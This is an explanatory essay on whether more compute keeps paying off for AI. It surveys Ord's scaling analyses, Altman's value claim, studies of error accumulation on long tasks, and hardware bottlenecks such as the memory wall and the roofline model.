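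Later models had returns similar to o1's. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reports that Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 improved at almost exactly the same rate on another version of the AIME, as did several OpenAI models on the first version of ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent often takes a hundred times as much inference compute, but some models level off below 80 per cent on some tests, and others improve more slowly.

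Users pay for inference every time they ask a question. A developer who spends ten times as much on training can spread the cost over every later use of the model, although a bigger model also costs more to run. Ord points out that if the same improvement comes from ten times the inference compute, every answer costs ten times as much.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

The training panel of the o1 chart covers reinforcement learning (RL), which developers apply after pre-training. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers.

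OpenAI later published a chart that extended the curve to o3. Accuracy on a version of the AIME rose from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. That is between 15 and 16 points for each tenfold increase, almost the same as in the o1 chart and half the gain from a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute.

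Ord checked this against later models. By his rule, ten times the RL compute should improve performance about as much as three times the inference compute. OpenAI had trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL compute it used for GPT-5. Ord assumed another tenfold increase, so only the comparison of o1 with o3 tests the rule.

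One reason for the low return may be that the model learns little from each attempt. In pre-training it gets a correction at every token, but in RL it may write thousands of tokens before getting a single mark, right or wrong. That mark carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits if the model already succeeds 99 times in 100. *The Scaling Series*, Ord's collection of these essays, estimates that RL gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

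A commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* pointed out a gap in this explanation. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, the line on a log-x chart would shift right but stay just as steep. The line would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Longer answers could have that effect, because models write more as RL proceeds. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times the steps, and the line is half as steep. Ord accepted the criticism and offered this calculation himself, but warned that it rests on some large assumptions. The commenter expects the gap to narrow as developers control the length of answers and spend more on training data.

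Ord also estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which used roughly 100 times the pre-training compute. He uses an estimate from Jones (2021) and the research group Epoch AI that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. He then doubles the number of zeros in 1,000 to convert inference compute into RL compute, which gives a factor of a million.

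This is the least certain number in the essay. Jones's estimate comes from programs that play the board game Hex, and because the conversion is used as an exponent, even a small error in it changes the result greatly. If RL needed one and a half times as many zeros as inference instead of twice as many, the factor would be about 32,000.

Ord's argument about the budget is stronger. Expanding RL added little to the total cost of training when RL was a small part of it. If RL costs 1 per cent as much as pre-training, ten times as much RL raises the total by only about 9 per cent. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In July 2025, the AI company xAI presented a chart suggesting that RL for its model Grok 4 already cost as much as pre-training.

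Another commenter argued that Ord's exchange rate misses the purpose of RL, because an older model given a hundred times longer to think would still level off at a lower accuracy than a newer one. Ord replied that RL helps mostly by letting a model make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, so developers pay for the training and users pay for the longer answers. His point about cost is good, but it doesn't answer the objection. If the older model cannot solve a problem however long it reasons, no amount of inference compute can replace the extra training.

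### From lower error to usefulness

Scaling laws don't measure how much a lower error is worth. A model can reduce its loss by getting better at spelling, dates or mathematical proof, and these improvements have very different value to a user. Ord acknowledges in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman claims.

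Readers questioned Ord about this in February 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum republished his essays and opened Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026). One reader cited OpenAI charts showing that the company's compute and revenue had both tripled each year, and asked whether rising value might cancel out rising costs. Ord replied that the match was so perfect that he was sceptical of it (*All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*). If compute caused the revenue, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would be almost exactly 1, compared with 0.05 for prediction error. He thought it more likely that growing revenue had allowed OpenAI to buy more compute.

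Scaling can also reduce a model's prediction error without making it more useful. Ord imagined a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would not become more useful. He suspects that something similar has happened with real models, whose training data already includes most books and is now expanded with sources such as Reddit comments. His example is GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he cited press reports that the model had disappointed OpenAI and noted that the company announced its plan to retire it about a month after launch.

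A commenter disagreed because GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Ord conceded that the evidence was subjective and open to dispute. OpenAI's choices are weak evidence too, since it may have dropped GPT-4.5 because reinforcement learning on smaller models was a better use of its money.

People in this dispute often use "diminishing returns" in two senses. The blog post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* reserves the phrase for results that are worse than the known power laws predict. Ord means that the power laws themselves describe a poor return. He thinks the practical benefit of each tenfold increase in pre-training compute has declined, but he doesn't claim that models have fallen short of the laws, and in the February discussion he said that the laws may well continue to hold.

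Some tasks may have thresholds, as oil exploration did when companies first had enough compute to model the ground in three dimensions. Half of a mathematical proof may be worth very little, so a small rise in ability could add a great deal of value if it allows a system to finish the proof. An answer that costs $100,000 might be well worth the price if it settles an open research question that a $100 answer cannot. A smooth curve of average accuracy would not show such a jump in value coming. Ord himself allows for one threshold, the point at which AI systems become good enough to find better algorithms for their successors.

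METR's data on how long a task AI agents can complete contain hints of increasing returns, but these may be due more to how METR ran the test than to the agents' abilities. Ord noticed that at low levels of compute, task length sometimes grew as the fifth power of compute or faster before levelling off. Greenblatt replied that METR had obtained the low-compute results by cutting agents off early. An agent that plans to finish just before its limit looks useless if it is stopped halfway, then seems to improve suddenly when the cutoff comes close to that limit. Ord agreed that this was a good point.

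In February 2026, Ord argued that every known way of scaling compute depends on inputs that grow exponentially, and that such growth cannot last. He accepted that new ways of scaling might keep replacing the old ones, as successive technologies did for Moore's law. Without them, he expected compute to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020.

Ben West, another participant, asked whether steady progress through 2026 would be evidence that developers had found a new way to scale. Ord expected only a slight slowdown that year, because developers could still increase RL compute about a hundredfold. He expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He added that RL mainly improves skills that a computer can grade, so benchmark scores had become a less reliable guide to other skills.

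## The case that usefulness rises faster than measured capability

One can accept Ord's account of scaling and still expect more compute to be worthwhile, because test scores and usefulness are different things. Sam Altman takes this position in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He grants that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. But he claims that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature". On this view, each equal step in capability multiplies value by a larger factor than the step before.

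Altman sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future. He runs OpenAI, which relies on investors to pay for ever larger computers, so he has a direct commercial interest in that conclusion. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong. In the same essay, he supports his claim that AI is getting cheaper by citing a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but he gives no figure for his claim about value.

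### What follows if value is exponential in capability

Suppose that capability I grows with the logarithm of compute C, and that value V grows exponentially with capability:

I = a ln C

V = e<sup>kI</sup>

Here a is the capability gained each time ln C rises by one, and k sets how fast value grows with capability. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

V = e<sup>ak ln C</sup> = C<sup>ak</sup>

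The exponential cancels the logarithm, so value is proportional to compute raised to the power ak. Returns are sublinear if ak is below 1, proportionate if it equals 1 and superlinear if it is above 1.

For example, if ten times the compute adds one point of capability, returns are proportionate when each added point multiplies value by ten.

| Each point of capability multiplies value by | ak | Value after 1,000 times the compute |
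|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 125 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 8,000 |

Capability is logarithmic in compute in every row, so the logarithm alone settles nothing.

Altman's claim is stronger than the equation for V, because "super-exponential" means that k rises with capability. If k rises without limit, ak must eventually pass 1, and returns to compute are superlinear from that point on. But an investor can't tell from the claim whether that point is one computer generation away or twenty.

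The size of ak also determines how long investment can keep growing. If the price of compute is fixed, spending has to grow as fast as compute does, so value eventually falls behind cost if ak is below 1. If the price falls, a lower ak is enough. For example, if a dollar buys twice as much compute each year and spending also doubles, compute quadruples each year, and value grows at least as fast as spending if ak is at least 0.5.

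### How small gains in accuracy add up over long tasks

There is a better argument than Altman's for thinking that value outruns test scores. Much paid work consists of long tasks in which one mistake can spoil the result. If a task has n steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is p<sup>n</sup>. The length that a system completes half the time is then:

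n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 | 99% |

The error rate in each row is a tenth of that in the row above, so the system can handle tasks about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to almost stop, because accuracy rises by 9 percentage points between the first two rows, then by 0.9, then by 0.09.

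This arithmetic shows how a percentage score can hide progress, but it doesn't make returns to compute proportionate. When errors are rare, the task length that a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. If the error rate falls as compute to the power −α, that length grows as compute to the power α. The exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 from the training laws describe prediction error, and nobody has shown that they apply to mistakes in a task. If they did, ten times the compute would increase the length by only 12 or 41 per cent.

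Each tenfold increase in inference compute cut the number of mistakes OpenAI's o1 made per right answer to about a quarter. At that rate, tenfold more compute would let it complete tasks four times as long, so task length would grow as the 0.6th power of compute. Value would still have to rise as roughly the 1.7th power of task length to keep up with compute. That could happen if a finished month-long project is worth far more than thirty separate days of work, but this is a claim about markets and doesn't follow from the formula.

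### The running-sum experiments

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) based this argument on long tasks and tested how far language models get through them. It noted that the length of software task AI agents can complete had been doubling every seven months, and that such growth needs only smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. To complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps half the time, a model needs an accuracy per step of 50, 71, 84, 92 and 96 per cent respectively.

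The test separates carrying out a plan from making one. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model therefore needs no outside knowledge and has nothing to plan.

Sinha and colleagues ran this on seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

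Larger models lasted for more turns, even though the first turn was already easy for most of the smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues write that these gains "do not seem diminishing", but they chose not to fit a scaling law because neither model family had more than four sizes. They also plotted the gains against model size, and training compute usually grows faster than model size because developers train larger models on more text.

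Reasoning made a much bigger difference. Another test measured how many words a model could receive at once and still return the correct total at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, none of the models tested, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters, could handle more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be right on 99.99 per cent of steps and Gemini on 99.81 per cent. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would then produce an 18-fold difference in the number of words handled.

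These results support the claim that short tests can understate progress. They are much weaker evidence about value, because the task is adding up a list of numbers, which an ordinary program can do at almost no cost. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. They also conclude only that continued investment might be worth its cost if the length of task a model can complete indicates its economic value.

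### When one error makes the next more likely

Qwen3-32B fell so far short of 69 turns partly because its accuracy dropped as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns that the model sees. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as that share rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which stayed almost perfect when the record was correct, became less accurate when it contained errors.

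Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at tasks instead of continuing a pattern, or because the record left out their earlier reasoning. Sinha and colleagues also read failed attempts at three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they warn that such judgements are subjective.

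Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found the same lack of independence between errors in stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the models carry out long strings of simple operations without tools, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. If errors were independent, the chance of a perfect answer would decline exponentially with length. In all 19 combinations of model and task, it stayed high at first and then fell faster than independent errors would predict. The drop came at between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the combination.

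This could undo much of the benefit of higher accuracy. In the formula that Hou and colleagues prefer, the error rate per step starts at β<sub>0</sub> and grows by a factor α with each step added to the task. Accuracy then collapses at a length of about:

N = 1 + ln(1/β<sub>0</sub>) / ln α

With α at 1.01, cutting the starting error rate tenfold adds about 230 steps to the limit, however long the limit was before, whereas it would multiply the limit by ten if errors were independent. But the formula is only one of four that fit the data about equally well, and better models may also have a lower α.

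On longer and more varied work, researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls as an agent continues. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fitted reasonably well with a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In February 2026 he withdrew that hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because a new analysis of the same data showed success rates falling more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk would predict.

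A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 per cent chance for each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, it completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of two-hour tasks. Its risk of failure seems to fall after the first hour, but only because it has already failed at most of the hard tasks.

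*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish the two explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same tasks to try to separate them. It found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested that the risk rises. The result could also mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

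Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes, reports that on one of its tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short tasks. Astra's scores fell much less when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so performance on long tasks depends on the software around a model as well as the model itself.

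### Catching mistakes along the way

The formula for long tasks also assumes that the system never repairs a mistake, which makes it too pessimistic. If a system makes an error on 1 per cent of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693 without improving the underlying model.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this furthest. Working mostly at the technology company Cognizant, they used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system handles each move as follows:

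1. It makes a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and supplies only the strategy, the previous move and the current position.
2. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since such answers are more often wrong.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the new position on.

If the model is right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion. The system completed every move correctly. In theory, the inference compute this method needs grows as s ln s, where s is the number of steps, so the length of task it can complete increases almost in proportion to that compute.

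That is the best return to compute in this argument, but it depends on an unusually convenient task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and each move had one right answer, which made votes easy to count. Voting also fails if most answers share the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues gained little from voting on their running sums. When they told models to check their earlier work, the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved because they often made new mistakes while checking.

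Splitting work into isolated steps has limits too. *LEAD* (2026) reports that strict splitting failed beyond size 11 on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, while a less strict method allowed OpenAI's o4-mini to reach size 13.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a single model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b, control a cryptographic calculation from start to finish. It had to make 196 calls to simple tools and copy four large numbers correctly from each stage to the next. With one provider hosting the model, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the researchers aborted them during development. The success rate is 62 per cent without those runs and 20 per cent with them, compared with the 14 per cent that a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step would give. Success collapsed when the model could no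 longer see its own earlier reasoning. A record of past work can therefore help or harm a model, depending on what it contains.

### Jobs with a pass mark

A second argument for rising value is that many jobs have a threshold, so a small improvement that takes a system past it may add a great deal of value. Suppose a 100-step job must be done without supervision and come out right 99 per cent of the time. A system with 99.9 per cent accuracy per step completes it correctly only 90 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent it meets the standard, so a gain of 0.09 percentage points per step makes the system worth buying for that job.

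Requiring higher reliability also limits agents to much shorter tasks. Ord calculates that if the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the tasks an agent completes 99 per cent of the time are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 50 seconds. Ord has since called the 99 per cent figure deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20. So nobody can say with much confidence how close current systems are to the thresholds that matter.

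Cost can also create a threshold. The Effective Altruism Forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* makes a rough calculation in which a person's cost rises in proportion to the length of a task, but an agent's cost per success rises exponentially because longer tasks need more attempts.

Suppose an agent costs a hundredth as much per attempt as a person, and checking whether it succeeded costs nothing. The agent is cheaper until its success rate falls below 1 per cent, which happens on tasks about 6.6 times as long as those it completes half the time. Cutting its cost per attempt by another factor of ten raises that multiple only to about 10. Doubling the length of task it completes half the time doubles the length at which it stops being cheaper, so reliability matters more than price on long tasks.

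The calculation assumes that a failed agent starts again from the beginning. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 1,000-step task would take about 23,000 attempts on average. If someone could check each step and repeat only the failures, the same task would take about 1 per cent more work than a flawless run. A system below the threshold can also be worth paying for when a person reviews its output. Altman describes a future software agent that would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would still be valuable.

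A threshold produces increasing returns only for a system just below it. Improving a system far below the threshold adds no value, and improving one that has already passed it may add none either. Across an economy with thousands of jobs and different thresholds, the jumps in usefulness would combine into a smooth curve. That curve would steepen only if each further step in capability opened up more valuable work than the last.

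### When the need is met

An AI system's value for a given use stops rising once it meets the need. A company that needs its invoices processed correctly will not pay much more for a system that could also prove theorems. Value can therefore keep growing exponentially only if people keep finding new uses, each more valuable than the ones before. Altman's main candidate is scientific research. He thinks faster research may surpass every other effect of AI, though he also expects some industries to change very little.

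Even if Altman is right about AI's value to society, investors may not receive much of it. He expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, and compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that people now hardly think about transistor companies. Cheap transistors were enormously valuable to their users, but to justify exponentially growing investment, Altman would have to show that investors will receive enough of the value to cover their costs. He doesn't attempt this in his essay.

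Altman's claim is also hard to test because intelligence has no agreed unit. Whether intelligence is "linearly increasing" depends on the scale, as it does when chess skill is measured by ratings or by odds of winning. If a step in intelligence were defined as a tenfold increase in compute, intelligence would rise with the logarithm of compute by definition. His claim about value would then be about how value responds to compute, which researchers could try to measure.

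## The case that conventional computers will stall however many transistors they have

Altman expects spending on computing to keep growing exponentially, but the money would buy much less if computers stopped improving. Some engineers and AI researchers think this will happen even if chip makers keep adding transistors. A processor can use extra transistors only if it can stay cool, divide its work and get data from memory fast enough.

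### Dennard scaling and dark silicon

For about thirty years, a smaller transistor was also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 how chip makers could get all three benefits at once. The power that a circuit uses as it switches is roughly:

P = C · V<sup>2</sup> · f

C is the circuit's capacitance, which determines how much charge it moves at a given voltage. V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose a chip maker shrinks a transistor by a factor of k in every dimension and lowers the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance also falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast, so its power becomes:

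(C/k) · (V/k)<sup>2</sup> · (k · f) = P/k<sup>2</sup>

The transistor also takes up 1/k<sup>2</sup> of its old area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. This is Dennard scaling. When k is 1.4, roughly the change from one generation of chips to the next, the same area holds twice as many transistors, each runs 40 per cent faster, and the chip gets no hotter.

Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because chip makers could no longer lower the voltage much. To do so without losing speed, they also had to lower the voltage at which a transistor turns on, which let more current leak through it when it was off. If the voltage stays fixed while the clock speed rises, each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit into the same area, so every generation produces twice as much heat per square millimetre. Chip makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, which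 have stayed near the 4 billion steps per second that Gropp reports.

Heat is still a problem at a fixed clock speed. The power each transistor uses falls by a factor of 1.4 per generation, but the number of transistors doubles, so running all of them takes 1.4 times the power after one generation and about four times the power after four. If the cooling system can only remove as much heat as before, about three quarters of the chip, which engineers call dark silicon, must be off or running slowly at any moment.

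This calculation is a worst case. Voltages have fallen a little since then, newer transistor designs leak less, and buyers have accepted hotter chips. *FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research report, puts the power of tightly integrated AI systems at over 1,000 watts. Designers also fill the area with memory, which usually gives off less heat than arithmetic circuits, and with specialised circuits that run only for certain tasks. Extra transistors therefore still help, but by themselves they no longer make an ordinary program faster.

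### Amdahl's law

The switch to several processors per chip ran into a limit that Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, had pointed out in 1967. If a share s of a program's work must run in sequence, and N processors divide the rest evenly, the program speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With 5 per cent of the work in sequence, the formula gives these results.

| Processors | Speed-up |
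|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 |

Going from 100 processors to 1,000 makes the program only 17 per cent faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people usually give a bigger machine a bigger job, as weather forecasters do when they divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes. The sequential part often grows more slowly than the rest, so it becomes a smaller share of the work. Training a language model also divides well, because thousands of processors can work on different pieces of text at the same time.

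Training still has sequential parts, though. Janapa Reddi (2026), in *MLSYS·IM*, gives the example of saving copies of a model in case the system crashes. Saving a model with 70 billion parameters means writing about a terabyte to storage, and adding processors does not make the storage faster. Suppose a cluster trains for ten minutes, then takes half a minute to save a copy. If it trained ten times faster, each cycle would shrink from 10.5 minutes to 1.5, so it would finish its work only seven times as fast.

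### From the von Neumann bottleneck to the memory wall

A processor can also sit idle while waiting for data. In his 1977 lecture, printed in 1978, Backus named the von Neumann bottleneck and complained that much of the traffic between processor and memory was addresses for finding useful data rather than the data itself. He mainly criticized programming languages, which he thought had led people to plan calculations one word at a time.

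Processors' computing power has grown by 60 per cent a year since the 1980s, while the performance of DRAM, the standard main memory, has grown by only 7 per cent a year, according to *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020). At those rates the gap doubles in less than two years.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the warnings back to 1990, when John Ousterhout found in tests of operating systems that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. William Wulf and Sally McKee called the problem the "memory wall" in 1995. They reasoned that if two speeds grow exponentially at different rates, the difference between them grows exponentially too.

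Suppose a processor performs one operation per clock cycle and finds the data for four operations in five in its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. It has to fetch the data for the fifth from DRAM. The arithmetic for five operations takes five cycles, so if the DRAM read takes longer than that, memory limits the processor's speed and faster arithmetic gains nothing. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) puts the delay of a DRAM read at 10 to 100 nanoseconds, which is 40 to 400 cycles at 4 billion cycles per second.

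Bigger caches postponed the problem by making such trips rarer. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) traces the growing complexity of caches from Intel's 386 processor to IBM's Power8 in 2014. But caches work best when a program uses the same data repeatedly. A large language model has to read through tens of gigabytes of parameters for each token it produces, and no ordinary cache can hold that much.

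Estimates of how fast the gap is growing differ a good deal. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years and bandwidth every four. The table converts these figures into growth over two years.

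| Source | Hardware | Peak arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gholami and colleagues | Servers over 20 years | 3.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Ma and Patterson | Nvidia GPUs, 2012 to 2022 | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| Epoch AI | 47 AI chips | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |

At the rates in the first row, arithmetic speed grows more than 500-fold relative to memory bandwidth over 20 years, but at those in the last row it grows only about 13-fold. Much of the difference probably comes from the width of the numbers. Epoch AI compared chips at the same width, and found that switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits brought a further tenfold gain in speed. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can do roughly twice as many operations per second. But each number is also half the size, so the same bandwidth delivers twice as many, and that part of the rise in arithmetic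 speed doesn't worsen the shortage of data.

Bandwidth has not stalled either. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor. Ma and Patterson list Nvidia's V100 with four stacks of 2016-generation HBM and its R100 with eight stacks of the 2026 generation. Their figures for each stack imply that maximum bandwidth per chip rose from 1.2 to 16.4 terabytes per second, or about 1.7 times every two years.

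AI models, however, have moved in the opposite direction from the chips. Li and colleagues calculate that the arithmetic available per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from Nvidia's V100 to its GB200. From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the arithmetic needed per token fell about tenfold relative to the memory the model takes up. One reason is that many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for each token but have to keep all of them in memory.

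Memory is also getting harder to improve. Earlier fourfold increases in the capacity of a DRAM chip took three to six years, but Ma and Patterson expect the one that began in 2014 to take more than ten. They also report that HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid DRAM by filling large chips with the kind of memory used in caches. Language models grew too large for that memory, and both companies later had to add DRAM.

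### The energy cost of moving data

Moving data also uses power, which chip designers have had to ration since Dennard scaling ended. The energy figures that engineers usually quote, given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), come from Horowitz's 2014 paper and describe chips with 45-nanometre features.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| Add two 32-bit numbers | 0.9 |
| Multiply two 32-bit numbers | 3.7 |
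| Read 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte cache | 10 |
| Read 64 bits from a 32-kilobyte cache | 20 |
| Read 64 bits from a 1-megabyte cache | 100 |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip | 1,300 to 2,600 |

A program that fetched two new 32-bit numbers from DRAM for each multiplication would use over 99 per cent of its energy fetching them. It would need to perform about 350 multiplications per fetch for the arithmetic to use as much energy as even the fetch that uses the least. Adding arithmetic circuits would not help such a program, even if the chip had enough power to run them.

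These chips are old, but Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, still use Horowitz's DRAM figures and write that the gap has not narrowed in proportion to processor improvements. Fetching data from HBM takes less energy, though. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for power and bandwidth imply about 1,900 picojoules per 64 bits for a standard DDR5 memory module, close to Horowitz's range, but only about 200 for a stack of HBM4. Placing memory next to the processor therefore saves around 90 per cent of the energy, although 200 picojoules is still far more than a multiplication uses.

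### One token on the roofline model

The roofline model, which Samuel Williams and colleagues introduced in 2009, shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. It depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. The highest speed the program can reach is:

operations per second = the smaller of peak arithmetic and (bandwidth × intensity)

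On a graph, this speed rises with intensity until it reaches a flat ceiling, which gives the model its name. The ceiling begins where intensity equals peak arithmetic speed divided by bandwidth.

A language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, stored in one byte each, might run on a chip that reads up to 3.35 terabytes per second from memory and performs up to about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100. To produce a token for one user, the chip reads every weight once and performs about two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition.

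- Reading the weights takes 70 × 10<sup>9</sup> bytes ÷ 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second, or about 21 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic takes 140 × 10<sup>9</sup> operations ÷ 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, or about 0.07 milliseconds.

The program's intensity is 2 operations per byte, but this chip needs about 600 to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Reading therefore takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, and the chip's utilisation is about a third of 1 per cent. The chip can produce at most 48 tokens per second. Doubling its bandwidth would raise that limit to 96, while doubling its peak arithmetic would not change it.

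When the model processes the user's prompt, arithmetic can take longer than reading the weights, because the model can process all the tokens together and use each weight many times. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes 70 milliseconds and reading the weights still takes 21, so faster arithmetic helps. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) found the same difference between processing a prompt and writing a reply. Raising bandwidth from 800 to 2,000 gigabytes per second made a model write 1.88 times as fast but cut the time it needed for the prompt by only 14 per cent.

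Serving many users at once also lets the chip reuse each weight, which can greatly raise the chip's utilisation. But the model also stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation and rereads them each time it writes a new token. Patel and Singh point out that each user has a separate store of these results, so one read cannot serve several users. They calculate that for LLaMA-2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, the store would take up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at 128,000.

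Janapa Reddi, a computer scientist at Harvard, built MLSYS·IM, a software model that estimates which part of an AI system limits its speed. One of its tests improves each part of the hardware by 10 per cent and recalculates the result. For Llama-3 8B generating text on an Nvidia A100, 10 per cent more bandwidth cut the estimated time per token by 8.8 per cent, while 10 per cent more peak arithmetic speed did not change it.

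The zero comes from a formula, not a measurement. Like the roofline model, MLSYS·IM uses only the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time, so reducing the shorter one can't change the result. The formula shows what follows if memory is the only limit, but it can't show that this is true in practice.

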